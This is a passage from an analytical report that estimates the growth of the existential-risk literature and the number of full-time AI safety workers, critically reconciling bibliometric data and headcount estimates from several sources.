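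A field that attracts new interest can easily outgrow science as a whole. *Mapping the Climate-Health Evidence Base (2007-2023)* (2026), a study of 22,695 records on climate change and health, found growth of about 10% a year. Existential-risk research grew more than twice as fast, but it started with very few papers, and a high growth rate is much easier to reach from a base of 10 papers than from several hundred.

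Growth in the number of papers also overstates growth in the number of researchers if each researcher publishes more. Tijssen and colleagues estimate that the average number of publications per university researcher rose from 2.0 in 2000 to 3.3 in 2021, with little change after 2015.

Wider database coverage can also look like growth. Scopus and Web of Science have both continued to add sources, as the NCSES appendix notes. Dividing by the total for all science removes some of this effect, but only roughly, because the field's series comes from OpenAlex. Full-text search can also exaggerate growth, because OpenAlex probably has the full text of a larger share of recent papers than of older ones. The National Science Board's *Publications Output* reports that 51% of articles were open access in 2022, up from 23% in 2003. If OpenAlex's full-text coverage grew by the same proportion, a search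 was about twice as likely to find a passing mention of existential risk in a paper from 2022 as in one from 2003.

Even with a deliberately severe correction for this increase in open access, the number of publications grew by 11% a year after allowing for the growth of science. The correction assumes that the search found every document through its full text and that the whole increase took place between 2010 and 2023. Neither assumption is true; many documents, for instance, use the search terms in their titles or abstracts.

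A late surge in AI papers may also have inflated the count, but it cannot explain most of the growth up to 2023. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the idea that AI might cause human extinction became a common topic of public debate, and more authors had reason to mention it in passing. However, Jehn and colleagues found that the proportions of the different clusters had stayed fairly similar since 2010, with AI usually making up about a quarter of the total. Removing a quarter of the documents from 2023 and none from 2010 lowers the growth rate only from 23% to 20%.

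| Correction to the 2010–2023 series | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15-fold | 23% |
| Remove a quarter of the 2023 documents, as if all AI papers were new | 11-fold | 20% |
| Divide by the growth of all science | 9-fold | 18% |
| Divide by the growth of all science and of open access | 4-fold | 11% |
| All of these together | 3-fold | 9% |

The table leaves out changes in vocabulary, which may matter most and are the hardest to measure. Jehn and colleagues date the term "existential risk" to 2002 and "global catastrophic risk" to 2008, two years before the series reaches 10 documents. A search for new terms will start near zero even if people had already done a lot of research under other names. If a specialist on asteroid impacts published one paper a year throughout the period and began to mention global catastrophic risk in 2015, the count would rise by one without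 any additional research. Loose use of "existential risk" would have a similar effect if it became more common over the period, since the screening removed only some of the irrelevant papers.

Comparison with TERRA suggests how large the effect could be. TERRA includes papers that never use the terms, and its relevant publications grew by only 4.3% a year between 2010 and 2017, while all science in Scopus grew by 3.4%. On that evidence, research about global catastrophes under any name grew only slightly faster than science as a whole. Because of its one-vote rule, however, TERRA also includes many papers of doubtful relevance, which could hide faster growth in the core of the field.

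Other evidence suggests that part of the growth was new research and not just existing work under a new label. Most of the documents that Jehn and colleagues found from before 2010 belong to their clusters on foundations and governance. The cluster on food security and resilience began only in 2015, and its papers draw directly on the field's founding texts. A small group of people wrote most of these papers, and many of them are about how to feed the world if a catastrophe blocks the sun.

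The explicitly labelled literature has therefore grown, but 23% a year is too high an estimate for the growth of research on the subject. For the self-described field, 10% to 20% seems more reasonable. Research on global catastrophes as a whole, including work without that label, probably grew much more slowly.

### What has happened since 2023?

No published yearly count appears to cover 2024, 2025 or 2026. Jehn and colleagues' data end midway through 2024, and Sundaram and Mani's totals also stop in that year.

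The field would publish about 280 documents in 2026 if its 23% growth rate had continued, or about 170 if it had grown at 4.2%, the rate for science as a whole. Both numbers are extrapolations, and they differ too much for the older data to give a reliable estimate of current output.

Anyone could get newer figures by rerunning the OpenAlex query from Jehn and colleagues and sorting the results by year. The new figures should replace the old series rather than extend it. *Coverage and Quality of OpenAlex Funding Data* (Sorgatz and Schniedermann, 2025) describes the database as "very dynamic" and under constant development, so a search today may find papers from 2015 that were missing in 2024. The results would also need fresh screening. Jehn and colleagues kept a third of theirs, but the relevant share could be quite different now if more authors mention existential risk from AI in papers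 about something else.

Interpreting a new count would also be harder than it was in 2024. World output in Scopus rose by about 7% that year, well above the average annual growth since 2010, and NCSES warns that such totals are less meaningful because of AI-generated articles and paper mills, which produce fraudulent papers and sell authorship of them. Anyone making a count for 2026 would have to compare it with this faster-growing total and check how many of the new papers were genuine research.

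## Which disciplines and which risks make up the literature?

Jehn and colleagues compared reference lists to sort the literature into ten clusters, which are the best available guide to what the field writes about. Only four of the clusters are hazards (artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics and biotechnology). The other six are approaches or concerns, such as governance or food security, so the clusters only partly show which risks the literature covers.

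### The ten clusters

The last column of the table condenses what Jehn and colleagues say about how closely each cluster's papers deal with global catastrophes.

| Cluster | Typical subjects | Connection to global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, estimates of tiny probabilities, duties to future generations, space settlement | Direct |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of control over AI, arms races, the moral status of digital minds | Mostly direct, but many papers concern nearer harms |
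| Climate change | Paths from warming to catastrophe, national security, dangers of geoengineering | Mixed |
| Governance | Solar geoengineering above all, also treaties and innovation | Mostly direct |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, the history of epidemics, public attitudes to risk | Usually loose |
| Transhumanism | Biological enhancement of human morality, longer lifespans | Mixed, with many irrelevant papers |
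| Food security and resilience | Food production without sunlight, island refuges | Direct |
| Risk management | Interlocking crises, supply chains, lessons from past disasters | Mixed |
| Reasoning and risk | Cognitive biases, the influence of science fiction, unpredictable events | Mixed |
| Emerging biotechnology | Synthetic biology, forecasts of new technologies, artificial life | Seldom explicit |

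AI is the largest cluster, and climate change is a close second. If AI's usual share of about a quarter holds for the whole collection, its cluster has roughly 275 of the 1,105 documents, and the eight clusters besides AI and climate change would average 70 to 80 each.

Some of the clusters are only loosely about existential risk. Most of the pandemic papers use "existential risk" to mean any grave danger. In the climate cluster, only two papers address what would count as an existential risk from climate change. Xu and Ramanathan's paper classes warming of more than 3°C as catastrophic and more than 5°C as worse than catastrophic. Huggel and colleagues' paper includes threats to the survival and basic needs of a single person or community, as well as threats to humanity.

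Transhumanism, the project of using science to overcome human limitations, appears in the literature partly because several early existential-risk researchers, including Bostrom, had ties to the movement. Persson and Savulescu, for example, argued in 2010 that making people biologically more moral, if possible, would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The clusters depend on what each paper cites, so their boundaries can be odd. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 survey of existential risks, falls in the food security cluster. Papers on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, are spread over at least three clusters.

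The clusters also differ in how much they draw on the field's founding texts. The Foundations cluster shares many references with the clusters on AI, climate change and food security. The other clusters overlap more with one another than with Foundations, which suggests that much of the literature uses the vocabulary of existential risk without much discussion of the ideas behind it.

Philosophical and critical work is probably more common than the clusters imply. About half of the documents the search found shared too few references with the rest to join any cluster. Jehn and colleagues looked through these by hand and found that most of the relevant ones, including many books, belonged with Foundations. Even Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*, one of the best-known critiques of the field, is outside all ten clusters.

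### From philosophy and governance to a wider spread

Between 2000 and 2010, papers on foundations and governance dominated the literature, and much of the discussion was philosophical. Since then the clusters have been more even in size. Governance's share of the total has shrunk steadily, a food security cluster appeared in 2015, and the pandemics cluster jumped in 2020.

A cluster's share can shrink while its number of papers grows. If governance had fallen from 30% of 10 papers in 2010 to 5% of 150 in 2023, its output would have risen from three papers to seven or eight. The early percentages are also unstable, because one paper more or less in 2010 changes a cluster's share by about ten percentage points.

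Jehn and colleagues note that research on degrowth, the idea that rich economies should shrink, has diversified in the same way. New fields often start with arguments about definitions and then branch out into specific problems, so the change may have little to do with existential risk in particular.

The wider spread may not last. The food security cluster relies on a small group of authors, several of them at ALLFED. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who appears to be Jehn, called the published study "a bit like a requiem to the field" because so much funding had moved to AI. The data end in mid-2024, too early to show the effect of that shift.

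### How much of the literature is about AI?

About a quarter of each year's publications belong to the AI cluster, which would be nearly 40 documents in 2023. Not all of them treat AI as an existential risk. Müller and Cannon, for instance, criticise the arguments that it is one, and others write about AI in public administration or ask whether a machine should have legal personhood.

Papers in nearly every other cluster also discuss AI to some extent. In the reasoning and risk cluster, most papers on a specific danger are about AI or other technologies. Counting every paper that discusses AI would therefore give well over a quarter of the literature, while counting only those that analyse how AI might end humanity would give less.

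Jehn and colleagues write that the field's attention to AI has "intensified over time", but this seems to conflict with their finding that the clusters' proportions have stayed fairly similar since 2010. The two claims could both be true if AI spread as a secondary theme through the other clusters. Still, the publication data show little sign that the field was turning away from other risks before mid-2024. One of the study's referees expected the focus on AI to persist because of recent progress in the technology.

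### Why some hazards are missing

Nuclear war, asteroid impacts and ecosystem collapse are on most lists of global catastrophic risks, but none has its own cluster in the literature. The evidence suggests that researchers neglect some of these hazards and that older communities study others under different names.

Nuclear war is not neglected outside the field. Boyd and Wilson searched the United Nations digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69% concerned nuclear war. Some of the field's own work on nuclear war is easy to miss because it is in the food security cluster, where nuclear war is a common reason for studying how to grow food without sunlight.

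However, the existence of an older community cannot be the whole explanation, because climate change has one too, with its own journals and vocabulary, and is still the second-largest cluster. According to Jehn and colleagues, that cluster mainly represents existential-risk researchers writing about the climate, not climate scientists adopting the field's terms. Researchers in the field could have written as much about nuclear war under the same label but didn't, perhaps because they thought nuclear specialists had the subject covered. Climate research is also so large that even a tiny fraction of it could fill a cluster, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Still, the comparison suggests that the self-described field pays less attention to nuclear war than the danger seems to warrant.

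The field's neglect of asteroids is easier to defend. Jehn and colleagues point out that a large impact is very unlikely in the near future and that its effects would resemble those of a super-eruption or a nuclear winter, which the food security papers already cover. Asteroids also have their own active community, known as planetary defence. Sundaram and Mani describe its International Asteroid Warning Network, which has more than 70 signatories. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late 2024, and its estimated chance of hitting the Earth then rose above 1%. The network coordinated observations that had ruled out the danger by April 2025. That asteroid was far too small to cause a global catastrophe, but the same telescopes and procedures would serve for a larger one.

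Ecosystem collapse is the risk most likely to be truly neglected. Ecologists study failing ecosystems in great detail, but the question here is whether such failures could kill a large share of humanity. Jehn and colleagues found a few papers that link global catastrophe to planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's natural systems remain stable, and they knew of a handful of others outside their collection. For nuclear war, by contrast, they could point to models of how smoke from burning cities would affect harvests. This difference suggests neglect, but it may also reflect their expertise, since several of them work on food after nuclear war and probably know that literature better than the one on ecosystems. An ecologist should repeat the search before anyone concludes that the work doesn't exist.

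Jehn and colleagues also found no document that explicitly examines wars between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, although political scientists have studied such wars for generations.

### Which topics do readers recognise?

TERRA, the Cambridge bibliography, offers another way to find the centre of the field. The hazards its volunteers agreed about more often are mostly those with their own cluster.

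| Hazard | Agreement above TERRA's average? | Own cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Natural pandemics | Yes | Yes |
| Dangers from space | Yes | No |
| War or terrorism | No | No |
| Ecosystem failure | No | No |
| Geological disasters | No | No |

Biotechnology had the highest agreement, at 74%, against an average of 56%. The gap is larger than it looks, because two readers who disagree still score 50%. If every paper had exactly two readers, these scores would mean that they agreed on about half of the biotechnology papers but only one paper in eight on average.

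Shackelford and colleagues warn against marginalising the risks that seem less typical of the field. They also consider whether people agree more about some risks because those risks are bigger, but war's agreement score is ordinary even though nuclear war is among the largest dangers. The breadth of the categories may matter more. "War or terrorism" includes many events that could never kill 10 million people, and most volcanic eruptions are local, so these categories contain more borderline papers for readers to disagree about.

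High agreement on a topic doesn't mean that it makes up much of the literature. In the biotechnology cluster, several papers on synthetic biology have no focus on catastrophe. This is consistent with high agreement because TERRA's score covers only papers that at least one reader had judged relevant. A paper about an engineered plague is easy to recognise as existential-risk research, even if most papers on engineered organisms are about something else.

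### Why the social sciences come first

Sundaram and Mani report that most of the Scopus documents for each term, "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", come from the social sciences. This may seem surprising, because philosophers founded the field and AI is its largest topic.

This is largely because Scopus and Web of Science assign subjects to journals, not to authors. If a philosopher publishes in a journal classed as social science, the article counts as social science. A journal can also have several subjects, so one article may count towards more than one discipline.

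AI is a topic as well as a discipline. A paper on military uses of AI may be political science, and one on the legal status of machines is law. Both would fall in the AI cluster without adding to the computer science total. Sundaram and Mani did not screen their results, so some of the social science papers must be irrelevant. The subject breakdown is therefore better evidence of where the work appears than of who does it.

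### Where the papers appear

No journal serves the whole field. *Futures*, which publishes research on long-term social and technological change, and *AI & Society* come closest. Jehn and colleagues say that *Futures* appears only in the Foundations cluster and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning and risk, although the reasoning and risk cluster also includes a 2018 *Futures* article on the Human Brain Project. Someone who read only one of the two journals would miss most of the field.

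Jehn and colleagues would like a dedicated journal that is free for authors and readers. They see *Futures* as too broad, and most of its articles are behind a paywall. However, they concede that the field may be too small to support a new journal, which would have only 30 papers a year to print if it attracted a fifth of the 150 or so published. Authors who publish in other fields' journals may also reach more of the specialists whose help they need, though the papers are harder for colleagues to find.

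Much technical research on AI never reaches a journal. For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) gathered work on AI alignment, the effort to ensure that AI benefits humans. Their collection included 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet been through peer review. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. In a survey from the same year by Thibodeau and colleagues, about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Both findings predate the surge of interest in AI that followed ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed.

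Adding the forum posts to the 1,105 documents would transform the apparent makeup of the field:

(275 + 2,138) ÷ (1,105 + 2,138) ≈ 74%

AI's share would rise from a quarter to about three-quarters if forum posts on AI were counted. That overstates AI's share of research effort, because a forum post may be only a few paragraphs long and the calculation adds no reports or posts on other risks. But a quarter is probably too low, because it leaves the forums out.

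## How many people work full-time on existential risk from AI?

According to the most detailed count, the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people worked in AI safety in 2025. That count comes from one person's spreadsheet, and most other figures have similar origins. There are no official statistics, so estimators list the relevant organisations, guess how many people at each one do relevant work, and add up the guesses. They also borrow from one another, so agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if they worked independently.

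### From 300 to 400 in 2022

The first widely repeated figure, about 300 people, came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Its guide, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, dates the estimate to 2022. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gives the estimate's 90% interval as 100 to 1,500. The data came from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field.

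In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised the figure to about 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. Three quarters of the 400 did technical research, such as experiments on how to make AI systems behave as intended. The rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy. The new figure combined three estimates, shown here with their 90% intervals.

| Method | Technical | Governance and strategy | Together |
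|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and researchers listed in AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Adaptation of an estimate by Gavin Leech, including academics | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese's list of organisations, slightly re-sorted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 | 419 |

A geometric mean multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, so the technical figure is

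(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

This gives a single high estimate less influence than an ordinary average would. The ordinary average here is 458 people in total. The totals of 347 and 348 don't strongly confirm each other, because both methods count staff at known organisations. The method that also tried to include academics gave almost twice as many people.

When 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400, it said that the number of researchers had not changed much and that it hoped the new estimate was better. It spent only about two days on the estimate because it thought more work wouldn't change anyone's decisions. That seems right for a person choosing a career, who would find the problem neglected at either 300 or 600 people. But the estimate is less helpful for measuring growth, because an error of that size could hide several years of it.

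80,000 Hours also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as running the organisations that employ the researchers. It calculated the ratio of all staff to researchers at organisations with enough data in AI Watch and applied it to the other organisations. The 90% interval was very wide, from 2 to 2,357.

80,000 Hours used McAleese's list for its third estimate. McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded research on self-driving cars and biased algorithms. The list had 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, 363 in all, which McAleese rounded to 300, 100 and 400. Eighty of the 277 technical researchers, including independent researchers and doctoral students, wrote on the AI Alignment Forum but didn't work at any listed organisation.

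McAleese added up the lower ends of the organisations' 95% ranges, and then the upper ends, to get a range of 140 to 761 for the total. That would be right only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel out and the range would be much narrower. But the range makes no allowance for organisations McAleese hadn't heard of.

Other people's estimates of the number of technical researchers in 2022 were lower. McAleese cites estimates of 100, 150 and 100 to 200. Informed estimates for that year thus differed by up to a factor of about three.

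### How the 2025 count was made

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) repeated the exercise with a longer list. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites. McAleese checked each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications before making an estimate, described in the post's comments as "an intuitive guess".

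The count was 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 67 active technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones. The largest entries are the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff and the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs each. Anthropic's technical safety staff and the Centre for the Governance of AI have 40 each. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, has 31. Most entries are far smaller, and many are one professor's research group.

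The post's text and tables don't quite agree. The technical table gives a total of 645, but its rows add up to 629. Subtracting 25 FTEs at three groups that closed in 2024 gives the 604 in the text. The 645 is probably left over from an earlier version, which listed Apart Research twice until a reader pointed it out. The non-technical table has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs, while the text gives 49 and 500. McAleese had promised to add more organisations, including AI companies, and may have updated only the text.

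These discrepancies don't change the rounded total of 1,100. But nobody edited or refereed the count, and precise-looking figures such as 604 are sums of guesses like 5, 10 and 15.

### How fast has the number grown?

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 counts directly gives higher rates. For technical staff, the calculation is

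(600 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26

| Comparison | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Curve fitted to technical FTEs, 2010–2025 | 21% |
| Technical, from 300 to 600 | 26% |
| Technical, unrounded, from 277 to 604 | 30% |
| Non-technical, from 100 to 500 | 71% |
| Total, from 400 to 1,100 | 40% |

The fitted rate is lower partly because McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, has 30 technical FTEs in 2025, so the model also gives it 30 in 2010, out of a total of only 50. A reader who was around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people then did what would have counted as research on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high and blamed the constant-size assumption.

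The growth model gives each organisation its 2025 headcount from the year it was founded, so the total can rise only when a new organisation opens. Anthropic, for example, had 15 technical safety researchers in McAleese's 2022 list and 40 in the 2025 one, but the model gives it 40 from its founding in 2021. The model's total for 2022 is 386 technical FTEs, well above the 277 McAleese counted at the time. Its growth from 2022 to 2025 is therefore only 16% a year.

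The 2022 post handled this better by assuming that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing to its current size. It found growth of 28% a year since 2000. Its curve predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the later count, mostly because its starting point was too low. Growth of 28% a year from 300 people in 2022 would have given 629 in 2025.

McAleese reports that a straight line fits the data for non-technical staff well and represents growth of about 30% a year. But a rising straight line can't have a constant percentage growth rate. A line from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025 rises by about 32 FTEs a year, which is more than 300% in the first year and 7% in the last.

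The 30% looks like the compound rate between the two ends:

(489 ÷ 10)^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 0.30

If so, the figure depends on one very doubtful entry. The only non-technical organisation in the table for 2010 is DeepMind, which is listed with ten policy staff, the number it had in 2025. If DeepMind had two policy staff in its first year, the same calculation gives 44%.

### How much of the growth comes from a longer list?

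The estimate of 40% annual growth for the whole field has a different weakness. McAleese searched more thoroughly in 2025 than in 2022, so some of the apparent newcomers were already working in the field in 2022. Comparing the two lists row by row gives a rough idea of how many.

| Where the 2025 FTEs work | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations on the 2022 list | 223 (up from 197) | 166 (up from 76) |
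| Organisations that existed by 2022 but weren't on the list | 143 | 128 |
| Organisations founded since 2022 | 238 | 195 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

The middle row holds 271 FTEs, a quarter of the total. It includes Stanford's Center for AI Safety, founded in 2018, and the AI Now Institute, founded in 2017. If these organisations were already at their 2025 size in 2022, and the people McAleese listed under "other" in 2022 worked at them, a complete list would have had about 340 technical and 204 non-technical FTEs in 2022. Growth to 2025 would then be 21% a year for technical staff, 34% for non-technical staff and 26% overall.

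Some of these organisations must have been smaller in 2022, so 26% is probably a little low. The 40% is almost certainly too high. Around 30% a year seems reasonable for the whole field, with governance and advocacy growing faster than technical research.

An older pair of estimates fits this. According to McAleese's 2022 post, Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about 30 technical AI safety researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022, which is growth of 27% a year. Todd's estimates are lower than McAleese's, but since they come from the same person and presumably use similar criteria, the growth rate is more trustworthy than either estimate.

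At least some of the growth is real, because 433 of the 1,093 FTEs in the tables are at organisations founded since 2022, which no earlier count could have included. These organisations include the UK AI Security Institute, which has 75 FTEs, and the European AI Office. Governments had almost no staff working on this subject in 2022.

The first row of the table is more doubtful. Technical staff at organisations on the 2022 list rose by only 13% in three years, during which OpenAI and Anthropic expanded enormously. OpenAI's figure fell from 20 to 15, and that of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley fell from 25 to 10. A researcher there told McAleese that 10 was a major undercount and that 18 would be closer. These changes probably reflect errors in the guesses more than real changes in staffing.

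### Who is missing from the count?

The 2025 analysis listed 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Several readers were surprised that the figures were so low, and one thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that the figures came from the companies' research agendas and publications, and included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. McAleese accepted that they might be too low, since the companies had grown quickly and other staff sometimes work on safety too.

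Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the 2025 model gives more than 100 for the same year. The reader argued that if each new count includes people whom earlier counts missed, the current figure probably misses many too, and the true number could be 50 to 100% higher.

McAleese suggested that the revision came from a longer list of organisations and from the constant-size assumption. For 2016, the assumption explains almost all of it. The organisations on the older growth table that existed by 2016 had 110 researchers at their full 2022 size, while those on the newer list have 108 at their full 2025 size. The extra people in 2016 come from the model and are not evidence that anyone is missing from today's count.

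The 143 technical FTEs at organisations missing from the 2022 list are better evidence. The 2022 count was short by 63 to 143 people, or 23% to 52%, depending on how many of those 143 were already among the 80 individuals under "other". If the 2025 count is short by the same proportion, the real technical total was between about 740 and 920. That supports at most the lower end of the reader's range, and it assumes that the omitted organisations were as big in 2022 as they are now.

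The technical list includes one research group at Peking University, but the Berkeley researcher pointed out that it omits other Chinese groups that openly describe themselves as working on AI safety. The researcher's more basic objection was that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. McAleese agreed and considered adding a category for people who do such work elsewhere.

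### Who is counted but works on something else?

The 2025 list also includes many people who may not be working on existential risk. McAleese's 2022 definition required that they were, but the 2025 post has no such definition. When a reader asked what it covered, McAleese said the technical organisations worked on alignment, security, interpretability, testing and resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its rules). Some of this work matters for existential risk, and some mainly helps companies sell reliable products. Lakera and Gray Swan AI, both on the list, are security businesses.

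Estimates for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge show how much the count depends on which work is included. In 2022 McAleese first estimated 10 FTEs, then cut this to 4 after a reader objected that few of the centre's researchers focused on AI safety. McAleese's 2025 estimate is 25. A researcher at the centre commented that it covers a very broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics and that maybe a quarter of its work bears on advanced AI, and McAleese offered to lower the figure. A quarter would be about 6 FTEs, which suggests that the centre's relevant staff grew from 4 to 6 and that the other 19 came from a looser definition.

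Similar doubts apply to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which have 15 FTEs each and study the effects of AI on society. They also apply to the European AI Office, which enforces a law that covers far more than catastrophic risk. Leaving out all three, along with three quarters of the Leverhulme Centre, would remove 99 FTEs, a fifth of the non-technical total. This correction is strict, since it would exclude some European AI Office staff who deal specifically with the dangers of the most powerful models.

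The technical list has fewer doubtful organisations, but it includes some people who support research rather than do it. MATS, Constellation, Apart Research and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which together have 78 FTEs, train researchers, give them office space or organise events for them. Some of these people do research themselves, but others would count among the 800 in complementary roles under 80,000 Hours' scheme.

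The figure of 1,100 is too low as an estimate of staff at organisations with some stake in AI safety, but it could be about right or even too high for people whose main aim is to prevent an existential catastrophe.

### Safety staff at the AI companies

A newer figure for the companies is much higher than McAleese's. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column of 18 March, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a news-digest summary, lists about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

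McAleese's tables have 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (85 technical and 20 non-technical), and nothing for xAI. Olson's total for all four companies is 373, three and a half times as large. Six months of hiring may explain some of the difference, but most of it must come from what each of them counted. Olson's total includes about 200 people at OpenAI, compared with McAleese's 25, and two or three at xAI. That leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, about twice McAleese's 80.

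Mentat points out that the column doesn't define a safety role. A company may use the term for jobs as different as alignment research, attempts to break a model before its release, moderation of abusive users and policy work. Some safety work, such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice to a distressed teenager, is valuable but doesn't reduce existential risk. The 373 is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the named companies' full-time staff on existential risk, and McAleese's 105 as a lower one.

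The 3.4% is also a little unfair to the companies, because their 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Comparing safety staff with researchers would be more informative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies on the order of 5,000. The 373 safety staff would be about 7% of that. This ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the two numbers cover different sets of companies and the 5,000 is extrapolated from a few firms that publish lists of contributors.

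It is harder to tell whether the share is rising or falling. One of McAleese's readers thought that the number of researchers who make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than the 21% for technical safety staff. But the 21% is too low because of the constant-size assumption, and a corrected rate would be close to 30%. Mentat reports that OpenAI was planning in March 2026 to nearly double its total headcount within the year, so its safety staff would have to grow as fast to keep their share.

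### Counting authors instead of staff

Conference papers offer a way to find people whom lists of organisations miss. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at large machine-learning and AI-ethics conferences and found 34 on AI safety in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

Each year, on average, the number of safety papers doubled while the number of staff grew by perhaps 30%. People at the dedicated organisations can't have become productive enough to explain the difference, so most of the new papers come from elsewhere. An automated classification of papers at ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, found 999 on safety in 2026. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder.

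If the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's count produced only that share of the research, the whole field would have

604 × (954 ÷ 150) ≈ 3,800

technical FTEs. This is surely too high. Staff at dedicated organisations put much of their work into reports and forum posts, so conference papers understate their share of the effort. The outsiders' papers may also have little to do with existential risk. Across the three largest machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, the same classification found 2,328 safety papers. Of these, 657 were on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. Only 34 were on scheming and deception by AI systems, and 9 were on how to control a system that might be working against its developers.

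Some of the growth in AI safety papers is probably relabelling, as in the wider existential-risk literature, with researchers now describing work on robustness as safety. The growth shows that AI safety has become a normal topic in computer science, but it is a poor guide to how many people have started working on existential risk.

Counting authors gives even larger numbers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. Its dataset includes 4,564 authors with more than one paper, who make up 22% of the total, so there must be about 20,700 authors in all. Most contributed to only one paper, and many work on fairness or privacy rather than safety.

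Converting these headcounts to FTEs requires guessing how much time people spend on the work. If the 4,564 repeat authors spent a fifth of their working year on safety or ethics, they would amount to about 900 FTEs, and if they spent half, about 2,300. Nobody has surveyed them on this. The study leaves out single-paper authors because its network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse. Excluding them also makes sense for a headcount, since a student who once helped with a jailbreak experiment hasn't joined the field in any lasting way.

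### The latest figures

No full count seems to exist for 2026. 80,000 Hours now cites McAleese's 1,100 but suspects this is an undercount, because it includes only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major risks from AI, not all of them on the danger that AI systems might seize power. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, another of its guides, also gives a few thousand. Neither guide explains how 80,000 Hours arrived at the number, so it is harder to assess than the estimate of 400 in 2022.

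Benjamin Todd told a reader of his newsletter that he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment (AI systems with the wrong goals). He based this on his knowledge of the organisations. He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, but that they were still unpublished. A published estimate with a method and an interval would be more useful than any of the informal ones.

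The number could be rising faster than before. By one estimate from spring 2026, fellowships that train people for technical AI safety research will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice McAleese's total. MATS, one of the most selective of these programmes, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in the field. If the same share of all the 2026 graduates did so, the field would more than double in a year.

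It almost certainly doesn't, because other programmes are shorter or less selective, some people attend more than one, and organisations report a shortage of experienced researchers to supervise newcomers. If a quarter of the graduates found full-time work in AI safety, the field would still gain 500 to 600 people, around 50% of the 2025 count, before subtracting those who left. Surveying graduates a year after their fellowships would show whether this is happening.

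At a growth rate of 26% to 40%, the 2025 total would reach about 1,400 to 1,500 FTEs by autumn 2026. Using Olson's figure for the companies instead of McAleese's would add about 200, and excluding staff who work on unrelated problems would subtract at least 100. A fair estimate for staff at dedicated organisations and company safety teams is therefore 1,500 to 2,000 FTEs at the end of 2026. The broader estimates of a few thousand are believable if they include academics and people who work on any severe risk from AI, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

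## How many people work on other existential risks, and how many in all?

Perhaps 200 to 700 people work full-time on existential risks other than AI, compared with 1,500 to 2,000 on AI. Nobody seems to have counted the whole field as carefully as McAleese counted AI safety, so the first range combines a few published estimates with some guesses.

### The 2013 roll call

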